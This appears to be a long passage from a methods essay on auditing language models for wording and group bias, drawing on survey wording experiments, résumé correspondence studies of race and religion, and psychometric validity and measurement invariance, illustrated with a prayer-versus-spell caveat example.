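In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith tried to find out which connotations led people to answer differently about "welfare" and "the poor". He tested the theory that "welfare" was a code word for race by comparing both wordings with 20 survey items about race. The associations were almost equal, averaging 0.228 for welfare and 0.237 for the poor in 1984. In most of the surveys he checked, people who opposed welfare spending tended to find their own taxes too high, but people who opposed spending on the poor didn't show this pattern. Smith concluded that questions about "welfare" also measure feelings about waste and bureaucracy.

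His test is worth copying, but it can't completely rule out the racial explanation, because a connotation that lowered everyone's support by a similar amount would leave the correlations about the same. Smith also looked up "welfare" in nine dictionaries, and none recorded a negative connotation. Auditors who rely on a dictionary to check a word pair could miss the most important difference between the words.

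The wording can also change which group looks more generous. Rasinski analysed data from 1986 in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*. When the question asked about "welfare", 23.5% of respondents who had been to college wanted more spending, against 18.3% of those who had stopped at high school. The order reversed when the question asked about "assistance to the poor", where 57.3% of the college group and 64.8% of the high school group wanted more.

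A more recent experiment gives reason to doubt that the word "welfare" produces the whole gap. In June 2024, YouGov asked half of 1,105 Americans about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. With about 550 people in each half, the poll could have missed a gap of a few points but not one of 40. Some questions in both versions named the recipients, and 56% of the combined sample said that people who are poor get too little. The General Social Survey swap both removes "welfare" and adds "the poor", and the addition may well account for much of the gap, although YouGov asked different questions of a different kind of sample.

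### "Global warming" and "climate change"

In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) report asking 2,267 members of an American web panel in 2009 whether they believed the phenomenon was happening. Among Republicans, 60.2% believed in "climate change" and 44.0% in "global warming". Democrats' answers hardly differed between the terms, at 86.4% and 86.9%. The apparent gap between the parties was 26.2 points with "climate change" and 42.9 with "global warming".

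The two versions differed in more than the label. One asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up", and the other whether it had been "changing". Anyone who thinks temperatures have gone up must also think they have changed, but someone who thinks they drift up and down can agree only with the second. Part of the gap could therefore come from people correctly reading two different questions. Schuldt and colleagues acknowledge that global warming and climate change are technically distinct, but they doubt that this explains the result, because the effect of wording didn't depend on education. That argument is reasonable for the scientific definitions but weaker for "going up" and "changing", because people can tell those apart whatever their education.

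A 2017 follow-up by Schuldt and two colleagues focused on the labels. Lab Manager's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance* reports that 74.4% of Republicans accepted climate change and 65.5% accepted global warming, while 94% of Democrats accepted each. The Republican gap was about 9 points, down from 16 in the earlier study. The cleaner comparison might explain the decrease, but so might the eight years between the studies.

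Later replications mostly found weaker effects. Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, repeated the original procedures with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and the wording no longer had a significant effect. Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023), in *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, ran a split ballot by telephone with about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. Belief that the phenomenon exists was 0.06 points higher on a four-point scale when the question used "climate change", and left-wing and right-wing respondents reacted alike. Their question about worry, in which only the label changed, showed no difference. They note that the existence question may have shown the strongest effect because they had to change its wording the most.

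A word's connotation can evidently depend on the country and the year. Auditors should therefore be careful about assuming that a published result for a pair of words holds for a model, which was trained on text written in many countries over many years.

### Are both answers real?

One interpretation of these gaps is that they are measurement artefacts. The respondent has one attitude, at least one question measures it badly, and better wording would remove the error. The other is that the words bring to mind different objects, or different sides of one object, and the respondent answers truthfully about each.

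The belief-sampling account supports the second reading. Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski set it out in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), and Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in a review of research on survey questions, credit cognitive models of this kind with influencing much of the field. To answer an attitude question, a person has to interpret it, retrieve relevant material from memory, form a judgement and choose one of the answers on offer. Most people don't have a finished opinion on welfare spending in storage. They think of a few considerations, depending on what the question brings to mind, and roughly average them. If n considerations come to mind, and consideration i favours more spending by an amount sᵢ, the judgement is

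J = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a woman holds five beliefs about public aid, scored here with invented values: children go hungry without it (+3), it helped her neighbour (+2), a decent country has a safety net (+1), offices waste the money (−2), and some people cheat (−3). "Assistance to the poor" reminds her of the first three, which average +2. "Welfare" reminds her of the safety net, the waste and the cheating, which average about −1.3. Both answers reflect what she believes, and she hasn't changed her mind between them. All five beliefs average +0.2, but there is no obvious reason to call that her true attitude, since that average gives every belief equal weight.

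The account also predicts that earlier questions will affect answers, because they leave some considerations fresh in memory. In a later climate experiment, summarised by the Real Good Center at the University of Florida, Republicans were less willing to limit emissions to reduce "global warming" than to reduce "climate change" when the question came directly after one about whether the phenomenon existed.

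Rasinski acknowledged that his evidence was indirect. If wording worked mainly by persuasion, its effects should be confined to people with little education or weak opinions. He had shown that they weren't, but he hadn't observed what people were thinking. Belief sampling also doesn't explain every gap. "Forbid" and "allow" seem to act on the last step, when people turn a judgement into an answer. Schuldt raises another possibility about that step, that a Republican who tells a pollster the climate isn't changing may be expressing opposition to regulation.

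The equivalent claim about a model would be that "spell" brings up candles and herbal drinks, and that the model adds caveats because of this content. If spells without risky instructions get as many caveats as spells with them, the content is a poor explanation for the caveats.

### Which survey methods work on a model?

Split ballots work on models, and in one respect they work better than on people, because an auditor can send both prompts to the same model in separate conversations, provided that any memory feature is off. Survey researchers need two groups because a person who sees both wordings may notice the comparison and try to be consistent. But unlike answers from a thousand survey respondents, a thousand answers from one model all come from the same system, so the auditor's standard error describes that model's randomness. A claim about language models in general would need a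 sample of models.

Survey organisations also use split ballots to manage changes in wording. The General Social Survey combines three ballots with two forms to make six versions of its questionnaire (NORC, 2022). In its 2021 survey, it introduced gender-neutral wordings for some questions on one form and kept the old wordings on the other. Auditors who revise a prompt could likewise use both wordings for one round, so that they don't mistake the effect of the revision for a change in the model.

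Auditors of language models can readily adopt the survey practice of using several wordings. Smith recommended it because asking only about "welfare" or only about "the poor" would mislead. A politician who saw only the welfare result might cut programmes that the public supports, and an administrator who saw only the result for the poor might overestimate support for her own programme. An auditor can add wordings much more easily than a pollster can, but they still need care. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers asked models to answer as particular survey respondents. They crossed casual and formal wording with two layouts for the respondent's profile, and wrote two further formal versions. The grammatical person still changed with the wording, so the researchers declined to attribute the effects to register alone.

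Cognitive interviews are harder to transfer. A researcher asks a few people to think aloud while they answer, put the question in their own words, or explain what they took a term to mean. This can reveal that one phrase has several meanings. Joan Fee's research on political language, which Smith describes, found that Americans used "big government" to mean four things: the welfare state, corporate power, federal control and bureaucracy.

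An auditor can ask a model how it interpreted "spell", but the reply is also generated text and may not describe what produced the original answer. People's accounts of their own thinking are imperfect too, but researchers have independent reasons to think people remember something of what they just did. It is safer to rely on human readers of the prompts and use the model's explanation only as a source of hypotheses.

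Smith's correlational method may be the most useful substitute. An auditor who suspects that caveats on spells reflect caution about claims to heal can send many models requests about spells, prayers, homeopathy and crystal healing. The suspicion is supported if the models that add the most caveats to spells also add the most to homeopathy, and if the number they add to spells is unrelated to the number they add to prayers.

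### Do language models show human wording effects?

Early models were sensitive to wording, but generally not in the way people are. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on questions built around wording effects known from surveys. Popular models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. These models are now several generations old. More recent studies don't all test the same effects, but they also give little reason to expect a model to react as a survey respondent would.

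*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) offers the closest recent parallel to "forbid" and "allow". The researchers asked models whether using a tool would be a wise choice, and estimated each model's criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it says yes. With the standard wording, all 16 models in this test looked cautious. The researchers then reversed the question in three ways, so that caution required the opposite answer. Only seven models stayed cautious under all three reversals, and four flipped under every one. Five rewordings that didn't reverse the question had little effect, with at least 15 models still cautious under each. The apparent caution of the four models that always flipped was probably a preference for a particular answer.

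People show the forbid/allow asymmetry in a consistent direction, but here the result varied from model to model. An auditor therefore can't estimate the effect of a connotation from human data and subtract it from a model's gap. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a useful design for yes-or-no questions. It words each question in five ways, including a neutral choice such as "Valid" or "Void", a plain yes-or-no question and a request to agree. In one version a "no" implies agreement, so an auditor can detect a model that simply favours one of the words.

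The size of a wording effect can also depend on the rest of the question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on tag questions, which end with a phrase such as "right?". When the question named both options, adding a tag lowered agreement by an average of 1.4 points, with significant decreases in 14 models and increases in 12. When the question asked whether to go with one option, the tag lowered agreement by 17.0 points, with significant decreases in 81 models and increases in none. Most of this difference came from how readily models agreed without a tag. The ranking of the models was more stable, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.56 between the original wording and the two alternatives. Auditors might likewise find that changing the template affects the size of the prayer/spell gap more than it affects how models rank on it.

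Political questionnaires have similar problems. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the items changed the size, and sometimes the direction, of the differences between a model's answers in different languages.

A model that reproduces a classic wording effect may have learned it from a description of the experiment, since the comparison of "forbid" and "allow" has been in textbooks for decades. New items make this less likely. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) includes such items alongside original survey questions, for example asking about Tony Blair and Gordon Brown instead of the American politicians in the original. An auditor could similarly test whether the "welfare" effect extends to an invented programme, described as welfare in one prompt and assistance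 in the other, with both prompts specifying the same recipients and benefits.

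## How do hiring experiments handle names and labels that signal several things?

In correspondence studies of discrimination, researchers send employers fictitious job applications that are alike on average except for one cue, usually a name, and count the replies. One reason researchers use this method is that employers, unlike survey respondents, don't know they are being studied. Matched-prompt audits derive from these experiments.

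The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They adapted the résumés of real job seekers in Boston and Chicago, sorted them into higher and lower quality, and answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads, usually with two résumés of each quality. In each pair, one résumé had a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Eight more years of work experience would raise the callback rate by about the same 3.2 percentage points.

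Earlier researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but two actors always differ in some way besides race, and these actors knew what the study was about. With written applications, researchers can send the same résumé to one employer under a white name and to another under a Black name, so the rest of the résumé doesn't explain any gap in employers' responses.

Bertrand and Mullainathan write that randomly assigning names to resumes guarantees that any differences are due solely to race. They qualify this in a footnote, where they say the effects are technically about "the racial soundingness of names." The experiment shows that names affect callbacks, but a conclusion about race also depends on what else employers infer from a name like "Lakisha".

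The averages also don't show how few employers produced the gap. Employers favoured the white applicants for 8.4% of the ads and the Black applicants for 3.5%. They treated both groups equally for the rest, mostly by calling nobody back, which happened for 83% of all ads. An auditor who sends many different requests should check for this too, because a small average gap could come from large differences on a few of them.

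### What a name signals

Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because many people didn't perceive them that way. They had also considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but decided against it because membership might convey more than race.

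Names can convey more than race. Marginal Revolution's *If Shemekia were Sally would she earn more?* (2003) quotes the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt as finding that more than 40% of Black girls born in California in recent years received a name that none of the roughly 100,000 white girls born there that year had. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2004) found that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Americans born in the previous two decades, which they hadn't been before. An employer who passes over Lakisha Washington might therefore be reacting to her race, to a guess that she grew up poor, or to both.

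Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were responding to the poor background a name might suggest rather than to race. They compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers of children with that name, and found little relationship. They also gave the applicants random addresses. If employers mainly held a poor background against Black applicants, a good address should have helped them more than it helped white applicants, but it didn't.

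The address result is useful evidence. The comparison of mothers is weaker because it compares names instead of résumés, so thousands of applications provide only a few names to compare. It also measures the actual background of people with a name, whereas employers act on their impressions. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022) measured those impressions in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Americans tended to think that people with names typical of Black and Hispanic Americans had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Stating the person's education didn't fully remove these differences, so a degree on the résumé may not either. The surveys didn't test whether these impressions affect callbacks, but they make the class explanation harder to dismiss.

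Fryer and Levitt also found that people with distinctively Black names did no worse in later life than people with other names who were born in similar circumstances. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with the résumé experiments, but argue that the two can be reconciled. One possibility is that an employer who rejects Lakisha's résumé would have rejected her at the interview anyway, so a different name would only have delayed the rejection. Similarly, if users who get an unhelpful answer about a spell rephrase the request, an audit that compares only first answers overstates the difference in what people end up with.

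Names within a racial group also differ in the social class they suggest. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly choose it, as they do Jalen and Nia. DaShawn and Tanisha are more common among the children of less educated mothers. A researcher who picks the names that people most readily recognise as Black will therefore tend to pick names that suggest a lower class.

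Avoiding those names creates a different problem. Suppose that employers care only about race, and that a share q of them recognise a name as Black. Then

measured gap = q × gap among employers who recognise the name

If that second gap is 4 points (an invented figure), a name that 95% of employers recognise produces a measured gap of 3.8 points, and a name that half of them recognise produces a gap of 2. A researcher might conclude that a middle-class name protects Black applicants, even though these employers ignored class. To tell the two explanations apart, she needs to know what race and class people infer from each name. A low caveat rate for a "Wiccan blessing" is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may not recognise the request as occult.

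Surnames add a complication that depends on location. Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, show that the probability that a person belongs to a particular race depends on the racial make-up of the area as well as on the surname. Suppose 2% of Black residents and 0.5% of white residents have a certain surname, and everyone is one or the other. In a city where 40% of residents are Black, the probability that someone with this name is Black is

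(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.005 × 0.60) = 73%

In a town where 5% are Black, it is only 17%. Context may affect a word in a prompt in a similar way. A model running a fantasy game probably interprets "spell" differently from one answering questions for a hospital.

One remedy is a validated name set, a list of names that people have already rated on the impressions they give. Bertrand and Mullainathan's street survey was a simple version, used mainly as a check on race. *Religion Versus Religiosity* (Devos, Lippens and Baert, 2026) used a Belgian set with ratings of how religious each name sounds and what social class it suggests, and adjusted its estimates for both. The adjustment works best when the ratings overlap across ethnic groups. If every Turkish name sounded more religious than every Belgian one, separating ethnicity from religiosity would require guessing how employers would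 treat a kind of name that isn't in the data.

### When one group is harder to judge

Callback rates can differ even if a name changes nothing except race and employers think equally well of both groups on average. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this argument in 1993. A résumé leaves out a lot that matters to an employer, who has to guess the rest. Suppose the employer's assessments have the same mean μ for both groups, but a larger standard deviation σ for one of them. If the employer calls back everyone above a threshold c, and the assessments follow a normal distribution, the callback rate is

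P(callback) = 1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a mean of 0, the rates are as follows.

| Threshold | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 75% |
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 2% | 9% |

A demanding employer calls only people at the top of the distribution, where the more variable group has more people, so this employer appears to favour that group. An employer with a threshold of −1 rejects only people at the bottom, where the more variable group also has more people, so this employer appears to discriminate against it. This happens even though both employers rate the two groups equally on average.

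The same thing could happen with refusals. Suppose a model estimates the risk of each request and refuses those above a threshold. "Spell" is rarer than "prayer" and has more distracting meanings, so the model's estimates might vary more across requests for spells. With the figures in the table and a threshold of 2, the model would refuse 2% of requests for prayers and 9% of requests for spells, even though it considered them equally risky on average. A very cautious model with a threshold of −1 would refuse prayers more often than spells.

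Users who ask for spells would still get more refusals from the first model, and could fairly complain. But the gap wouldn't support the claim that the model treats spells as more dangerous in general. It is unknown whether rare words make a model's judgements more variable. To test this, an auditor could have the model rate the risk of many requests from 0 to 10, then compare both the average and the spread of the ratings. This helps only if the ratings predict which requests the model refuses.

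The economist David Neumark proposed a correction in 2012 that doesn't require access to employers' assessments. It uses features that improve an application, such as experience, and assumes that they are worth the same to an employer whatever the applicant's race. If assessments of one group vary more, the same improvement is smaller relative to that spread, so it moves fewer of the group's members across the threshold. Researchers can therefore use the difference in how much the improvement helps each group to estimate how much more the assessments of one group vary.

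Bertrand and Mullainathan's data allow a rough version of this calculation. They used a third of their sample to find which résumé features predicted callbacks, then split the remaining résumés into a weaker and a stronger half. The callback rate rose from 7.18% in the weaker half to 13.60% in the stronger half for white names, and from 5.37% to 8.60% for Black names. On the normal distribution, these increases correspond to 0.36 standard deviations for white applicants and 0.24 for Black applicants. If employers value a stronger résumé equally for both groups, the standard deviation for Black applicants is 0.36/0.24, or about 1.5, times that for white applicants.

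Since callbacks were rare, a larger spread would have helped the Black applicants, so the callback rates would understate the difference in employers' average opinions. But the estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.7, so the true ratio could easily be 1. Employers may also have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would itself be discrimination and would violate the assumption behind the correction.

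An auditor could apply Neumark's idea by adding the same risky detail, such as a herbal drink to take before surgery, to requests for prayers and spells. She would have to assume that the drink raises the model's estimate of risk equally for both kinds of request.

### An invented religion

Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided using membership of an organisation as a cue, but religion is difficult to signal without it. The sociologists Bradley Wright and Michael Wallace used student groups to signal religion in two experiments, one in New England and one in the American South, sending employers 9,600 résumés in total. As Wright explains in Christianity Today, the four fictitious applicants were two men and two women who had recently graduated and whose names had no obvious ethnic or religious connection. The researchers sent all four résumés to each of 2,400 job listings and randomly chose which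 groups to mention. An applicant might have been president of the "University Muslim Student Group", for example, or treasurer of the "University Catholic Association".

The labels on the résumés were Catholic, Evangelical Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Pagan, Atheist and Wallonian, an invented religion named after Wallonia, a region of Belgium. Control résumés left the label out, as in "University Student Group". Across both experiments, employers made about 20 calls and emails for every 100 control résumés and 12.6 for every 100 résumés with the Muslim label.

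The New England experiment used 6,400 of the résumés, according to UConn Today's *Great Resume, Too Bad About Your Religion* (2014). Applicants with any of the seven labels received 19% fewer contacts than the control group. Muslims received 32% fewer emails and 48% fewer phone calls, although The American Conservative's *Religious Discrimination Found in the Workplace* gives those figures as 38% and 41%. Both accounts report that Muslims fared worst.

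The Southern experiment used the other 3,200 résumés. The journalist Joshua Levitt (2014), in *Survey Says Resumes Listing Jewish Affiliation Get More Callbacks*, reports the share of résumés that got a phone or email response.

| Label | Response rate in the South |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 18.2% |
| Jewish | 16.5% |
| Evangelical Christian | 15.8% |
| Pagan | 13.3% |
| Catholic | 13.0% |
| Wallonian | 13.0% |
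| Atheist | 12.0% |
| Muslim | 10.7% |

Accounts of the pagan result differ. Wright says that the pagan résumés "did relatively well" across the two experiments, and they fall in the middle of the table. But the researchers' 2014 paper on the South, as quoted by The Society Pages, lists pagans, Muslims and atheists as the groups that suffered the most discrimination. *Got religion on campus?* (Grossman, 2014) reports that in New England, pagans received 27% fewer phone calls than the control group. They did slightly better than Wallonians, and Catholics received 29% fewer calls than the control group. The abstract of the 2013 paper on New England, quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Studies*, mentions evidence of discrimination against atheists, Catholics and pagans.

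These statements may be based on different outcomes. The Southern paper used eight indicators, and some measured more than whether an applicant got a reply, such as whether the reply came early or whether no other applicant got one. A group could have an ordinary response rate and still do badly on the other indicators.

The samples are also too small to rank the groups in the middle. With about 400 résumés per label, the difference between two response rates near 13% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The pagan rate is 0.3 points above the Wallonian rate and 2.6 points above the Muslim rate, and neither difference is clearly more than chance. The Muslim rate is 7.5 points below the control rate, or about three standard errors, and the pagan rate is 4.9 points below it, or just under two standard errors.

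Pagans probably faced a penalty, since the results were similar in two regions. But the experiments don't show what caused it or that it was larger than the penalty for Catholics. The 2014 paper discusses a theory that employers respond to a religion's social standing. The paper describes Jews as having high education and income and pagans as low on both, so "Pagan" may suggest class, much as a name does. The paper found that this theory explained the results for some groups but not others.

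### What "Wallonian" controls for

Because the Wallonian religion is invented, no employer can have had a bad experience with a Wallonian or read about the religion in the news. A penalty for Wallonians must therefore come from something other than the religion's reputation. Possible causes include a general dislike of religion on résumés and suspicion of anything unfamiliar. Wallace favoured the second, and told Grossman that employers were reacting to "a fear of the unknown."

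But employers may not have read "Wallonian" as a religion without a reputation, because nothing in "University Wallonian Student Group" indicates that the group is religious. They might reasonably have taken it for a club for students from Wallonia, so the penalty could reflect a guess about nationality. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask a separate group of employers what they thought the word meant.

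Even if every employer took it for a religion, its unfamiliarity could have an effect that better-known religions avoid. As a simple model, suppose that a known religion loses g points because it is a religion and r points because of its reputation, while the invented one loses g points for the same reason and u points because nobody has heard of it. Then

known religion's penalty − Wallonian penalty = r − u

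In the South, the penalty was 7.5 points for Muslims and 5.2 for Wallonians, so the effect of reputation minus the effect of unfamiliarity (r − u) is 2.3 points. If employers penalize unfamiliarity at all, the Muslim label's reputation accounts for more than 2.3 points, and the comparison understates its effect. For Catholics, r − u is zero. Nearly every American employer has heard of Catholics, so "fear of the unknown" can't explain their penalty, and employers may have responded to Catholics and Wallonians at equal rates for different reasons. Comparisons between real and invented labels in prompts need the same caution.

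The control résumés listed the applicant as treasurer of a "University Student Association," which an employer might take for an elected position in student government. That could be more impressive than running a religious club, so part of the gap between the control and the seven labels might reflect employers' preference for student government experience. A chess or hiking club would have made a better comparison. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between two of the religions, since those résumés all listed the same kind of group.

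Both experiments also signalled religion with only one line of the résumé. Wright suspects that some employers never noticed it, and that a Muslim or Arabic name would have increased the penalty. Yukich, in *Muslims Need Not Apply*, points out that the studies focused on a single element of Muslim identity. Adding such a name would have made the religion harder to miss, but it would also have signalled ethnicity.

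Valfort (2018), in *Anti-Muslim Discrimination in France*, compared applicants of Muslim and Christian background from the same country of origin and varied how religious they seemed. Across more than 6,200 job ads, the disadvantage for Muslims who weren't religious was too small to be statistically significant. If she had used only religious applicants, she couldn't have found this and might have attributed religious Muslims' whole disadvantage to being Muslim.

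### Varying three cues separately

Devos and colleagues varied three cues independently. Between April and June 2026, they asked 177 recruiters in Belgium to each rate four fictitious school leavers for a job in the recruiter's own organisation. This was a survey experiment, so the recruiters knew they were taking part in a study.

Candidates had Belgian, Polish or Turkish names. Some photographs included a religious signal, either a cross pendant for Christians, a headscarf for Muslim women or a beard for Muslim men. Every candidate volunteered, either for a local community organisation or at a Catholic church or mosque. Because the cues varied separately, a candidate with a Belgian name could volunteer at a mosque.

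For *The impact of religious identity on hiring outcomes*, Baert, Devos and Lippens (2026) wanted photographs of faces that didn't signal ethnicity. They had 142 people with hiring experience rate 48 photographs on a scale from Belgian to minority origin, and kept the eight closest to the middle. According to the study's registration, they couldn't find enough photographs within a narrow margin of the midpoint. In the analysis, they adjusted for the remaining differences between the photographs.

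Recruiters rated from 0 to 10 whether the candidate should go through to the next round and how religious the candidate seemed. The table gives the average effect of each cue.

| Cue | Effect on interview rating | Standard error | Effect on perceived religiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious volunteering | −0.68 | 0.24 | +1.61 |
| Minority name | −0.32 | 0.36 | +1.12 |
| Visible religious signal | −0.27 | 0.23 | +0.63 |

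Only volunteering had a statistically significant effect on the interview rating. Recruiters clearly noticed the minority names and the pendants, since both made candidates seem more religious. This rules out unnoticed pendants as the reason for their lack of a significant effect. However, the standard errors are large, and a minority name could easily have as big an effect as volunteering.

Accounting for perceived religiosity reduced the volunteering penalty only from 0.676 to 0.639. The penalty should have mostly disappeared if recruiters were reacting to how religious a candidate seemed. Volunteering raised perceived religiosity by 1.611 points, and each point lowered the interview rating by 0.023, so perceived religiosity accounts for 0.037, or about 5% of the penalty. The real share may be larger, because a single rating is an imprecise measure of what a recruiter thinks, but the result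 suggests that a cue may not work through the impression it was designed to create.

Recruiters expected colleagues to be less willing to work with the religious volunteers, by 0.65 points. They also rated these candidates 0.58 points less open to new ideas, but not less honest or careful. Devos and colleagues conclude that volunteering at a church or mosque suggests attachment to a community outside the mainstream. That is plausible, but all the candidates volunteered somewhere. If volunteering for a community organisation makes a candidate more attractive, some of the apparent penalty for religious volunteers may only be the lack of that advantage. Including candidates who didn't volunteer would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

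The size of the effect is also uncertain. Recruiters may hide attitudes they think will look bad, so the researchers checked for this in two ways. When they gave more weight to recruiters whose answers seemed more truthful on a separate test, the volunteering penalty fell to 0.31 and was no longer significant. When they excluded recruiters with a strong tendency to give socially desirable answers, it rose to 0.85. The original estimate remained significant after two of three corrections for testing several effects at once.

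In the Belgian study, Christian and Muslim volunteers received similar penalties, whereas Muslims did worst among the American applicants. The Belgian study may have been too small to detect a difference, and its recruiters were giving opinions in a survey instead of deciding whom to call.

The recruiters also guessed each candidate's religion. They gave lower interview ratings to candidates they took for Christians (by 0.72 points), atheists (0.64) and Muslims (0.48) than to candidates whose religion they couldn't identify. Devos and colleagues treat these differences as associations because they randomly assigned the cues but not the guesses. A recruiter who looks hard for signs of religion may also judge everyone more harshly. An auditor who asks a model to guess a writer's religion, and then finds more caveats where it guessed "pagan", has also found only an association. The guess may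 have led to the caveats, or something else in the prompt may have produced both.

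## What does psychometrics require before two prompts count as equivalent?

Psychometrics studies when people's answers to a test support a conclusion about a hidden property, such as intelligence or belief in the supernatural. It treats two questions as equivalent only if they measure the same property, in units of the same size, starting from the same zero.

### Checking a test without an outside standard

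An employer can easily check a typing test by comparing scores with how fast people type at work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) deals with the harder case, in which nobody has a trustworthy outside measure of the property being tested. Cronbach and Meehl wrote it after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent several years deciding what to investigate about a test before publishing it.

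Their solution was to write down how the property should relate to other things, some of them observable, and then test those predictions. They called these relationships a nomological network. The word "nomological" is derived from Greek and means "lawful", as Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network*. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, people should score higher just before an exam than a week after it. If they don't, the questionnaire or the theory of anxiety is flawed.

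An auditor can do the same with the gap in caveats between prayers and spells. Each explanation of the gap makes predictions about prompts she hasn't tried.

| Explanation of the original gap | Prayer or spell for dry weather at a picnic | Christian or Wiccan blessing before surgery |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats the traditions unequally | Gap | Gap |
| The model is cautious about claims to heal | No gap | Little or no gap |
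| The model reacts to the vocabulary of fantasy games | Gap | No gap |

Real results would probably be messier, since several explanations can be partly true. Even psychologists often skip such tests. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that nobody therefore knows whether many popular measures are valid.

### Messick's two threats

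The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* for a single judgement of validity that covers both what a score means and what happens when people act on it. He objected to treating different kinds of validity as separate and interchangeable.

A test score can misrepresent the construct it is meant to measure in two ways. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, as when difficult English in a maths test lowers the scores of weak readers. Construct under-representation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when a maths test covers only arithmetic.

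The prayer/spell pair has both faults. Register, rarity and the other meanings of "spell" can all change the caveat rate even if the model treats religions equally. The pair also covers only one pagan practice, one situation and one kind of unequal treatment, so it could miss a model that adds no caveats but gives pagans shorter, colder or more mocking answers.

Fixing one fault can make the other worse. The plainer "Wiccan blessing" removes some irrelevant variance but leaves out the word many pagans would use. An auditor who collects real requests from pagan and Christian users covers more of the construct, but those requests will also differ in topic, length and tone.

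Messick's concern with consequences also applies to the audit. If a company responded to it by removing every caveat from spells, some users would lose a useful warning. Messick also wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", so an auditor can say how well the evidence supports her interpretation without declaring the audit valid or invalid.

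### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether a score depends more on the construct or on the method of measuring it. Researchers measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and correlate all the scores. The measures have convergent validity if different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity if measures of different constructs can be told apart.

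Suppose an auditor tests 50 models for unequal treatment of religions and for caution about legal matters. She measures each trait in two ways, by counting caveats in the models' answers and by asking the models to rate how appropriate various requests are. The correlations below are invented.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Religion by caveats, religion by ratings | 0.30 |
| Religion by caveats, law by caveats | 0.70 |
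| Religion by caveats, law by ratings | 0.10 |

The caveat-based religion score correlates more strongly with caveats about tenancy letters than with the other measure of religion. It seems to reflect mostly how often a model adds caveats. An auditor who had calculated only the 0.30 correlation between the two religion measures might have reported modest support for her measure. The comparison with an unrelated construct exposes the problem.

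The methods also have to differ enough that they are unlikely to share the same fault. If an auditor replaced "spell" with "hex" and found a similar gap, the two measures would agree, but both words are common in fantasy games, and that association could have produced both gaps.

### Items that work differently for different groups

An item is biased in the technical sense when people who are equal on the trait answer it differently because of their group. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Irwin, in *Age and Sex Differences in Paranormal Beliefs*, describes the affected items as ones that groups such as women and men can understand differently. If θ is a person's level of the trait, an item is free of the problem when

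P(agree | θ, group) = P(agree | θ)

Once θ is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer. For example, here are invented rates of agreement with "Witches do exist", a statement on a questionnaire about belief in the paranormal.

| | Low paranormal belief | High paranormal belief |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 10% | 60% |
| Younger people | 30% | 60% |

The item fails among people with low belief, perhaps because the younger ones know somebody who practises modern witchcraft and agree with it as a statement of fact.

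A difference between groups isn't enough to show bias. Suppose that the younger people with low belief had also agreed 10% of the time, and that 30% of older people and 70% of younger people had high belief. Then 25% of older people and 45% of younger people would agree overall, but the item would still be working properly because the groups differ in belief.

Measurement invariance is the same idea applied to a whole questionnaire, and it comes in levels. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in every group. Metric invariance means that each item is equally strongly related to the trait in every group. Scalar invariance adds that people with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average, whatever their group. Configural invariance alone is like comparing Celsius with Fahrenheit, where both readings rise with heat but the degrees differ in size. Metric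 invariance without scalar invariance is like comparing Celsius with kelvin, where the degrees are the same size but the zeros differ, so changes are comparable but readings are not.

Comparing the averages of two groups requires scalar invariance, the strictest of the three levels of invariance. A matched-prompt audit also requires it, because its main result is a difference between averages.

### The dispute over the Revised Paranormal Belief Scale

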